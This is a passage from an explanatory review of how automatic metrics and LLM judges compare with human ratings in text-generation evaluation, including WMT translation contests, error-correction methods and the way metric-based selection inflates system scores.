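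Entrants could not know how the new scores would relate to the old ones. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe an LLM judge for the task. They also had to use a threshold to convert its scores into a verdict of "error-free" or "contains errors". The best threshold depends on how strict the annotators are, so Garland and Berger looked for a prompt whose results changed little when the threshold moved, even if another prompt did better at its best threshold on old data.

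### Metrics that agree with each other

An evaluator might hope that several metrics are safer than one. Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, tested this on nine data sets of chatbot replies, image descriptions, summaries and translations. For each input they ranked the systems' outputs by every automatic metric and by every human criterion, such as readability or faithfulness to the content. Then they counted how often two rankings put a pair of outputs in opposite orders:

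| Rankings compared | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|
| Two human criteria | 16% |
| Two automatic metrics | 20% |
| A human criterion and an automatic metric | 35% |

Colombo and colleagues also trained a model to predict human ratings from all the metrics. On new data, the Kendall's tau between its predictions and the ratings rarely exceeded 0.4. Human ratings on one criterion predicted those on another much better, although the criteria were meant to be independent. The researchers suggest that good systems tend to be good at everything. People may also rate a text they like highly on every criterion, which would make the human rankings look more alike than the qualities they represent.

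This study mainly used metrics that compare an output with a reference, such as word-overlap metrics, so the result may not hold for LLM judges. It does apply to evaluations like the E2E Challenge. If five word-overlap metrics rank the systems in the same order, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

### Models of metric error

If evaluators know how often a metric is wrong, they can allow for its errors. von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, worked this out for metrics that label each output as adequate or inadequate. Suppose that a metric accepts 70% of adequate outputs and rejects 70% of inadequate ones. If 65% of system A's outputs are adequate, the metric accepts

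0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 56%

of them. If 55% of system B's outputs are adequate, it accepts 52%. The true gap of 10 points has shrunk to 4. The evaluator can recover the true share from the accepted share:

true share = (accepted share + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.7 − 1)

For A this gives 0.26/0.4, or 65%. But dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the sampling error by 2.5, so if about half of the outputs are adequate, about six metric ratings (2.5² = 6.25) provide as much information as one human rating. With a 60% accurate metric it takes 25 ratings, and with a 52% accurate one it takes 625.

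Von Däniken and colleagues calculated the smallest gap, in percentage points, that is significant with a metric of 70% accuracy. The numbers of ratings are per system:

| Human ratings | No metric ratings | 1,000 metric ratings | 10,000 metric ratings | 50,000 metric ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 13.4 | 8.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2,500 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
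| 5,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Separating two systems that are 2 points apart takes nearly 5,000 human ratings of each, or 2,500 human ratings plus 10,000 metric ratings. Even then, the test would detect the difference only half the time (50% power). For 80% power with the same number of ratings, the gap has to be about 1.4 times as large.

The table also assumes that the evaluator knows the metric's accuracy exactly, but in practice it has to be estimated from human ratings. On English-to-German data from WMT's 2021 contest, von Däniken and colleagues counted a translation as adequate if experts had found no error in it. By that standard, the learned metric BLEURT was about 60% accurate and BLEU about 52%. Three of the systems produced adequate translations in 67%, 64% and 58% of cases. With 527 human ratings per system, the third was significantly worse than the other two, which did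 not differ significantly from each other. With only 100 human ratings, no pair differed significantly, and adding 1,000 ratings from either metric did not change that. The researchers calculated that even a billion BLEU ratings would not have helped, because BLEU's accuracy cannot be estimated precisely enough from 527 human ratings.

A metric's accuracy may also differ between systems, as von Däniken and colleagues found in preliminary experiments. Suppose the metric in the example accepts 40% of B's inadequate outputs instead of 30%, perhaps because they are more fluent. It then accepts 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 56.5% of B's outputs, slightly more than the 56% it accepts of A's, although A is 10 points better. The correction works only if the evaluator estimates the error rates separately for each system.

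The same group extended the idea to comparisons in which each input produces a win, a loss or a draw. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, first counted how often the conclusions from a metric matched those from human ratings when both went through an ordinary significance test. The figures are averages over several metrics:

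| Task | Same conclusion | Difference only by the metric | Difference only by people | Opposite conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 47% | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| Summaries (relevance) | 55% | 23% | 3% | 19% |
| Translation | 52% | 31% | 10% | 7% |

Deriu and colleagues call the metrics overconfident because they often showed differences that the human ratings did not. Some of those differences may be real. For the summaries, each pair of systems had 11,000 metric ratings but only 100 human ratings, too few to detect a small difference. The small number of human ratings does not explain the cases where both tests were significant but favored different systems.

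Their remedy uses a statistical model to estimate from human ratings how often the metric misclassifies wins, losses and draws for each pair of systems, and widens the uncertainty accordingly. The evaluator then collects human ratings in batches, tests each pair after every batch, and stops rating a pair once the difference between the two systems is significant.

In their summary, Deriu and colleagues report that the procedure agreed with the full human evaluation in 95% of cases while using about half of the annotations. Their detailed results show lower agreement, around 90% for chatbots and summaries and 65% for translation, though the procedure never reversed a human verdict. It needed 40% of the annotations on average with metrics and 43% without them, so most of the saving came from stopping early on easy pairs.

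In the other 35% of translation cases, the procedure found a difference that the full human evaluation had not. Deriu and colleagues attribute such cases to the extra metric ratings, but the rate was also 35% when the procedure used no metric. Repeated testing is a more likely cause. Someone who tests two equally good systems at the 5% level after each of ten equal-sized batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false positive.

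### Prediction-powered evaluation

Another way to combine the two kinds of rating does not require a model of the metric's errors. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted a statistical method called *prediction-powered inference* to comparisons between systems. People rate both systems' outputs for some of the inputs, and the metric scores them for all the inputs. The estimated gap in quality is

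λ × (average metric gap on the unrated inputs) + average of (human gap − λ × metric gap) on the rated inputs

With λ = 1, this is the metric's verdict plus a correction for the amount by which it differs from people. For example, take 1,000 inputs, of which people have rated 100. On the 900 unrated inputs, A leads by 1.0 point on the metric. On the 100 rated ones, A leads by 1.4 points on the metric, but people put A behind by 0.8. The estimate is

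1.0 + (−0.8 − 1.4) = −1.2

so B is better by 1.2 points. The human ratings alone gave a lead of 0.8 for B. The metric shows that the rated inputs happened to suit A slightly better than the rest did, by 0.4 points, and the estimate allows for this.

A constant bias in the metric cancels out. If the metric had given A another two points on every input, the gap would have been 3.0 on the unrated inputs and 3.4 on the rated ones, and the estimate would still be −1.2. The formal-style bonus described at the start of this section would therefore not bias the estimate. Other biases also cancel on average over many samples, as long as the rated inputs are a random sample.

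The number λ sets how much weight the metric gets, and the best value depends on the correlation r between the human and the metric gaps from input to input. With that value, and with L rated and U unrated inputs, the variance of the estimate falls by a proportion of

r² × U / (L + U)

compared with using the human ratings alone. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 makes the 100 human ratings worth about 109, a correlation of 0.5 makes them worth 129, and one of 0.7 makes them worth 179. If there are many more unrated inputs than rated ones, the saving is close to r². Gao and colleagues average r² over all pairs of systems and call the result the *prediction-powered saving ratio*. A metric with a ratio of 0.4 saves about 40% of the human ratings.

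A metric with a large constant bias can save as much work as an unbiased one. So can a metric that is consistently wrong, because the correlation is squared, which removes its sign. The saving ratio ranked metrics quite differently from measures of agreement about whole systems, and more like measures based on single segments. It also separated metrics more clearly. For Japanese to English, 500 of 595 pairs of metrics differed significantly on the saving ratio, against 338 on soft pairwise accuracy.

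Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT data sets from 2022 to 2024, treating the average gap in human ratings over all inputs as the true gap. In each trial they used human ratings for 20 to 200 inputs and only metric scores for another 800. The 95% confidence intervals from the LLM judge GEMBA alone were narrow but contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined human ratings with metric scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. In a direct comparison of two metrics, MetricX narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU did.

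The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. WMT25 chose half of its data for human rating because the systems' translations differed most there. That half is not a random sample, so the correction learned on it may not hold for the other half. The method also assumes that a system's score is the average of its segment scores, which rules out corpus BLEU. With few human ratings, the usual test based on the normal distribution can give too many false positives. Gao and colleagues offer a version of random swapping that reverses an input's human gap and metric gap together, which kept the error rate under control in their simulations.

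### References made by machines

Any metric that uses references depends on their quality too. For ten language pairs in the 2026 translation contest, no person had written or edited a reference. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, describe how they built *pseudo-references*, machine translations that stand in for human ones, for these pairs and six others:

1. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with up to five different prompts, which gave as many as 26 candidates per document.
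2. Three learned metrics that need no reference (MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL) scored the candidates.
3. A program chose one candidate per document, mainly by its MetricX score.
4. GPT-5.5 edited 29 of the chosen translations whose scores were poor.

Choosing a single candidate by metric score is unreliable. On translations from WMT25, the three metrics agreed with human preferences for only 56% to 58% of pairs, barely better than chance. Among the best translations, from which the candidate is chosen, MetricX had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores, but the other two had only 0.07 and 0.17. Kanojia and colleagues therefore used MetricX to choose.

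The metrics could also score a translation in the wrong language better than one in the right language, which is a serious flaw. A first version of the selection program, which combined the rankings from MetricX and CometKiwi, appeared to choose a translation in the wrong language for 154 documents, although nine of these were correct Indonesian that the language detector had mistaken for Malay. Many of the others were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task was to translate into Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. For one film dialogue, MetricX predicted an error of 1.65 for a Russian text and 2.58 for the best Kazakh translation, and all three metrics scored the Russian text better. Subtracting a penalty for the wrong language removed every such case and hardly changed the average MetricX score.

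Human raters later scored the references on a scale of 100. Where the program had kept a translation from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest models, the reference scored within two points of the best systems in the contest. References from a smaller model specialised in translation scored 14 to 17 points below those systems.

Even so, the pseudo-references ranked systems well. Kanojia and colleagues scored the contest's systems with chrF and compared the ranking with the human one. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, Kendall's tau for 30 systems was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human references. A tau of 0.83 means that about 91% of system pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Poor references can still produce a good ranking if they lower every system's score by a similar amount. Over all 16 language pairs and 38 systems, tau with the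 pseudo-references was 0.63. The comparison with human references used one metric and only the six language pairs that had them, so it gives little evidence about the other ten, where WMT most needed a substitute.

A reference written by one of the competing systems can lower the other systems' scores more than that system's. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the pseudo-references and had the highest chrF against them, 64.0, but was eighth in the human ranking. If writing 23% of the references raises a system's score by 20 points on those documents, its overall score rises by 0.23 × 20, or 4.6 points, which could easily decide which system ranks first.

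The mismatch for GPT-5.5 is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Its wording may be close to what most translators would write, in which case it would also score well against human references. Kanojia and colleagues published the origin of every reference, so evaluators can test this by scoring each system only on documents for which another model supplied the reference. A system then can't gain by matching its own text, but it may still benefit from sharing a style with a reference model from the same developer.

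## What happened when shared tasks checked automatic rankings against people?

Organisers can tell how well an automatic ranking worked only if people also rate the systems' outputs. The E2E Challenge and WMT organisers collected such ratings, and people often put a different system first than the automatic metrics did.

### Quality and naturalness in the E2E Challenge

Dušek and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge quality and naturalness separately. For quality, workers saw the list of facts along with the descriptions. For naturalness, they saw only the descriptions and judged whether a native speaker could have written them. The workers gave 2,979 rankings for quality and 4,239 for naturalness.

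TUDA ranked 14th of 21 on the metrics but came second to Slug on quality. Word-overlap metrics probably gave its hand-written templates low scores because the references rarely used the same phrases. A worker who reads one TUDA description at a time has no reason to object to the templates.

Sheff2 was 19th on the metrics, first on naturalness and last on quality. It produced short, clean sentences like the one about Clowns, which left out the customer rating and turned a coffee shop into a pub. A worker who sees only the sentence can't notice either mistake. The metrics were close to the human ranking on quality because a short output that omits facts also misses many of the references' words. If the organisers had asked only about naturalness, the least accurate descriptions would have ranked first.

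### Different winners in translation

In WMT's 2024 translation contest, Unbabel-Tower70B led every automatic ranking, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet won most often with human judges. For 2025 the organisers added more metrics and combined them using AutoRank. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in AutoRank for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also judged.

People scored the translations from 0 to 100, except for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, where they marked errors and a formula calculated the score. Kocmi and colleagues report that the best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that the organisers ran with a standard prompt. It had a higher human score than Shy-hunyuan-MT for 14 of the 16 language pairs. The table shows translation from English, with each system's rank range in brackets. AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT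 first in every row.

| Target language | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 63.2 (5) | 77.6 (2) |
| Estonian | 70.3 (5–6) | 78.8 (2) |
| Japanese | 79.9 (8–12) | 85.8 (2–4) |
| Russian | 80.2 (2) | 83.4 (1) |
| Italian | 78.7 (1–4) | 79.4 (1–4) |
| Chinese | 88.2 (2–4) | 83.8 (6–11) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 (11–16) | 60.6 (4) |

Kocmi and colleagues report that Gemini won 14 language pairs, counting only machine systems. A human translation ranked above it in four of the 14, so Gemini was in the top cluster of the full ranking for ten. They also report that Gemini matched or beat the human translation in ten pairs. One of the ten must be Italian, which had no human translation in the ranking, so the comparison holds for nine.

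The full rankings from AutoRank and the human scores agreed much better in some languages than in others. The next table shows how often the two put a pair of machine systems in the same order, leaving out ties.

| Target language (from English) | Pairs in the same order | First by AutoRank | Its place among machines with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 91% | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 4th |
| Bhojpuri | 84% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st |
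| Russian | 75% | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 2nd |
| Egyptian Arabic | 40% | Shy-hunyuan-MT | joint 12th |

For Icelandic, AutoRank's overall order closely matched the human ranking, but it put the wrong system first. The human scores ran from 10.5 to 77.6, so most pairs of systems were easy to order. Three of the pairs that AutoRank ordered wrongly included the system it ranked first.

For Egyptian Arabic, AutoRank did worse than chance. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the dialect, and people scored some of them close to zero. Kocmi and colleagues think that metrics that estimate quality without a reference would probably miss this error, because they usually receive no information about the target language.

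### How a system can score higher than it deserves

Kocmi and colleagues suspect that some systems scored too high because their developers had used metrics to build them. Developers can do this in several ways:

- In *quality-estimation reranking*, the system writes several translations of a text. A metric that needs no reference scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score.
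- In *minimum Bayes risk decoding* (MBR), the program compares each candidate with the other candidates, as if they were references. It keeps the one with the highest average score.
- In training on a metric, the model writes several translations, the metric scores them, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more likely in future.

Some translations get a high metric score because they are good and others because the metric overrates them. Selecting by the score collects both. Suppose that a system writes eight translations of each text and that their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. The metric's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and the two have a correlation r of 0.5. The standard deviation of the metric scores is then 4/0.5, or 8 points. The highest of eight normally distributed values is on average 1.42 standard deviations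 above the mean, so selection has these effects:

- gain on the metric = 1.42 × 8 = 11.4 points
- gain in quality = 1.42 × 0.5 × 4 = 2.8 points

The real share of the gain is r², which is a quarter here. A rival that starts 5 points better and doesn't select its outputs would now trail by 6.4 points on the metric, although its translations are still 2.2 points better.

Ranking the systems with a different metric removes the false gain of 8.5 points only if the two metrics make unrelated errors. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, half of the false gain remains, and the second metric shows a gain of 7.1 points. Averaging several metrics reduces the false gain but may not remove it. Suppose that a ranking averages five metrics: the one the developers used for selection, two whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with its errors, and two with unrelated errors. The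 average gain is 6.3 points, which still puts the system ahead of the better rival.

Recent systems are good enough that r can be very low. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested this on about 200 texts each for English to Chinese and English to Russian, using human scores from WMT25. For each text, they drew eight translations at random from the outputs of up to 18 systems and checked how often a metric or judge picked the one that people had scored highest. A random guess would be right about 12.5% of the time, or slightly more when translations tie for the highest score.

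| Selector | English to Chinese | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 (larger version) | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 15.2% | 11.0% |
| LLM judge (Gemini-3.5-Flash) | 20.2% | 36.0% |

The judge compared the translations two at a time, in both orders, and ranked them by number of wins. For Russian, Kendall's tau between its ranking and the human one was 0.31, compared with 0.09 for the best learned metric. If the scores are roughly normal, these values imply correlations of about 0.46 and 0.13, so about 21% of a gain from selecting with the judge would be real, compared with about 2% for the metric.

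Both shares are probably too low, because errors in the human scores also reduce the correlations. The test was also unusually hard for the learned metrics because several systems had already used such metrics to select their outputs, which removes differences that a metric could have detected.

### How well the evidence supports this explanation

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it with two rewards, the learned metric XCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge. The judge was DeepSeek-V3 with GEMBA, a standard prompt for rating translations. Three of AutoRank's five metrics, a smaller version of XCOMET and two other LLM judges with the same kind of prompt, were closely related to these rewards. Combining metrics did not prevent the false lead, since Shy-hunyuan-MT came first for all 14 language pairs on which the organisers used several metrics.

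This evidence is still circumstantial, because people did not rate a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without these rewards. Kocmi and colleagues say only that the training may explain the discrepancy. Their conclusion mentions bias from MBR, but their overview of the submissions doesn't list MBR for this system. Training on a metric has a similar effect to selecting outputs with one, and these results don't separate the two effects.

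A better comparison is between two versions of one model. The organisers collected translations from Cohere's CommandA, and a team entered CommandA-WMT, the same model after further training on preferred translations, with MBR to select the outputs. GPT-4.1 is included for comparison because the organisers ran it with the standard prompt, as they did CommandA. The table shows how far CommandA-WMT and GPT-4.1 were ahead of CommandA, in AutoRank units and in points out of 100 for human scores.

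| Language pair | CommandA-WMT, AutoRank | CommandA-WMT, people | GPT-4.1, AutoRank | GPT-4.1, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | +3.3 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +5.7 |
| Czech to German | +2.7 | −1.2 | +2.4 | +2.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | +3.5 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +3.9 |
| English to Italian | +5.8 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +5.8 |
| English to Czech | +5.2 | +6.2 | +4.8 | +4.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | +4.5 | −39.4 | +1.9 | +3.0 |

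In five of the six rows, people rated CommandA-WMT lower relative to its AutoRank than they rated GPT-4.1. For Czech to Ukrainian, the two systems had the same AutoRank, but people scored GPT-4.1 higher by 3.4 points. Selecting by a metric should produce this pattern. The tuned model improved in four rows, so the additional training and selection helped, but AutoRank usually overstated how much.

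The comparison does not separate the effect of MBR from that of training. CommandA was also one of the two LLM judges in AutoRank and may have given a closely related system higher scores. In Egyptian Arabic, the tuned version probably used more formal Arabic, an error that has little to do with exploiting a metric.

Other WMT25 systems fit the explanation less well. Algharb and Wenyiil both used MBR and quality-estimation reranking, and both ranked high in the human evaluation. Algharb was alone in first place for English to Chinese, and both were among the systems sharing the top three places for English to Ukrainian. The overview lists neither method for UvA-MT, which was joint fourth by AutoRank for English to Russian but tenth among the machine systems in the human evaluation. Its developers trained it on synthetic data, which may bring in a metric's preferences if they used a metric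 to choose the examples, but the overview doesn't say whether they did.

Simpler metrics offer a partial check. For Bhojpuri, the organisers used only chrF++, which was not one of Shy-hunyuan-MT's training rewards. chrF++ and people ranked the same system first, and chrF++ put Shy-hunyuan-MT, which people ranked last, near the bottom. For Maasai, however, chrF++ ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, while people placed it fifth among the machine systems. Two language pairs are too few, and these languages too unusual, to show that word-overlap metrics avoid the problem in general.

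### The 2026 contest

WMT kept automatic scores out of the 2026 ranking, so the comparisons come from participants. Kanojia and colleagues analysed the released human ratings, which cover 48 systems and more than 100,000 annotated items.

Their own entry consisted of their pseudo-references, which a program had chosen mainly by MetricX score. This is large-scale quality-estimation reranking. The candidates included translations from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the entry could have consisted entirely of those two systems' translations.

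On 1,579 of the 2,292 documents that people rated, MetricX gave its best score to a translation from one of the smaller open models. On those documents, the pseudo-references chosen with MetricX scored 69.8 with people, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which competed as a separate system, scored 80.8. On the other 713 documents, the scores were 83.1 and 84.3. Kanojia and colleagues roughly estimate that using only translations from the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, would have raised the entry's overall score from 75.9 to 81.3.

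The next table shows the MetricX scores of each model's candidates (lower is better) and people's ratings of the ones the program chose.

| Model | Mean MetricX error, all candidates | Mean human score, chosen candidates |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya-Expanse | 12.53 | 67.1 |
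| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 62.6 |

Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.07, taking a lower error as better. This figure is rough because the human scores come from different documents for each model, but the comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same documents also suggest little agreement between the two rankings.

Selection that exploits errors in a metric caused only part of the loss. The loss was largest on the spoken documents, where the pseudo-references taken from open models scored 23.5 to 25.5 points below the six strongest systems. Annotators judged these translations against the video, while MetricX scored them using only a transcript that could contain errors, so a translation could fit the transcript and still be wrong. A better metric with the same input might not have solved this.

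LLM judges can also disagree with people about human translation. The judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* gave machine translations that a person had corrected the best average rank of any entry (1.3). Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The paper suggests that the judge either favoured polished work over first drafts, or accepted translations that followed the source closely and marked down the freer choices of a human translator. It leaves the question to the official evaluation.

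In the human ratings analysed by Kanojia and colleagues, translations written from scratch came first overall and post-edited ones ranked lower, which supports the second explanation. Only six of the 16 language pairs in that analysis had human translations, so their average covers different texts from those of most systems. Even so, the reversal is large enough to cast doubt on the judge's ranking of human work.

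As developers learn to distrust learned metrics, some now train with LLM judges instead. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes Cohere's WMT26 system. Its developers kept synthetic training translations only if an LLM judge scored them above 70, and they used a judge as the reward in reinforcement learning. They chose to submit the system's translations without minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. On the WMT26 test set, the model scored 83.6 with an LLM judge and Google Translate scored 68.2. On another test set, they scored 80.6 and 80.8 with xCOMET.

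A judge that resembles the training signal would produce such a contrast. But WMT26 also asked systems to follow instructions about style and format, which an ordinary translation service may ignore, so much of the 15-point gap may be real. The reinforcement learning step in training also barely changed the average judge score, from 80.1 to 80.0, and worsened results in some languages with little training data. The researchers attributed the worse results to the judge's weakness in those languages and fixed them with another round of training.

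### How reliable are the human rankings?

Human ratings settle these disputes only as far as the raters are reliable. In WMT25, all the annotators for a language pair scored one common set of translations, and Kocmi and colleagues calculated the average correlation between their scores:

| Translation from English into | Annotators | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 |
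| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 |
| Russian | 6 | 0.36 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 |

Annotators agree more easily when translations differ greatly in quality. For Egyptian Arabic, they had to tell usable dialect from text in the wrong variety, whereas the Chinese translations were mostly good. When two annotators' ratings have a correlation of 0.23, their average has a correlation of only about √(2 × 0.23/1.23), or 0.61, with the average of a very large group. The system scores are much steadier because each averages several hundred ratings, but averaging does not remove a bias that annotators share.

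Gemini's 14 wins include translation into Maasai, which Kocmi and colleagues call largely unusable. Its score of 9.8 out of 100 was the highest, and even the human translation scored only 9.6. Gemini also won Czech to German and English to Czech, but a single person did all the annotation, so agreement between annotators can't be measured and the rankings could reflect that person's taste.

A second evaluation of the Serbian translations shows how much rankings can change with the annotator. An experienced researcher noticed that official annotators had missed obvious errors and marked correct passages as wrong. Some had also marked every word of a translation as an error because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, yet gave such translations scores from 10 to 90. The researcher rescored 40 documents for eight systems and a human translation:

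| Entry | Official score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 87.4 |
| Human translation | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Claude 4 | 85.9 | 63.2 |
| GemTrans | 84.2 | 81.1 |
| ONLINE-B | 84.0 | 70.7 |
| UvA-MT | 81.7 | 64.8 |
| CUNI-SFT | 54.2 | 41.4 |

30 of the 36 pairs (83%) are in the same order in both evaluations. All six disagreements involve GPT-4.1 or Claude 4, which the researcher placed lower. The second evaluation is one person's opinion, so it does not show which order is right. But an automatic metric that agreed with the official ranking on 83% of such close pairs would do as well as this human expert.

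The human translations also ranked lower than a gold standard should, reaching the top cluster for only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. For English to Russian, the human translation had a rank range of 9–11, below eight machine systems. Different agencies translated for different language pairs, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that such translations may contain errors and do not get the checking that published books get. Annotators may also have preferred the machines' style. For WMT26 the organisers changed the translators' instructions and encouraged post-editing, so the first place that translations from scratch took that year is not directly comparable with these results.

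A human ranking can only include the systems that people judge. WMT25 used AutoRank to choose about 18 systems per language pair, with some places reserved for small open models. Across the 16 pairs, people judged 291 combinations of system and language pair and did not judge another 306. For Egyptian Arabic, CommandA ranked 15th by AutoRank among the 18 judged systems, but people ranked it second among the machines. IRB-MT ranked 17th by AutoRank and sixth by human judgment. The 19 systems that AutoRank excluded may also have included good ones. Comparing the two rankings would not reveal such an error, because the excluded systems have no human scores. WMT planned no such preselection for 2026.

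The way evaluators average the ratings can also change a system's place. In the WMT26 data, a spoken document is a single item, while a software document has 25 on average. Spoken texts therefore make up 20% of the pseudo-references' rated segments but 66% of their documents. Kanojia and colleagues averaged the scores of the 44 systems in their 16 language pairs in both ways:

| Entry | Place, averaging over segments | Place, averaging over documents |
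|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 1 | 1 |
| Human post-editing | 8 | 2 |
| Pseudo-references | 13 | 20 |

Resampling the segments gave the pseudo-references a 95% rank interval of 11 to 15, which reflects uncertainty from the choice of segments. The same ratings place them 20th, outside that interval, when every document counts equally.
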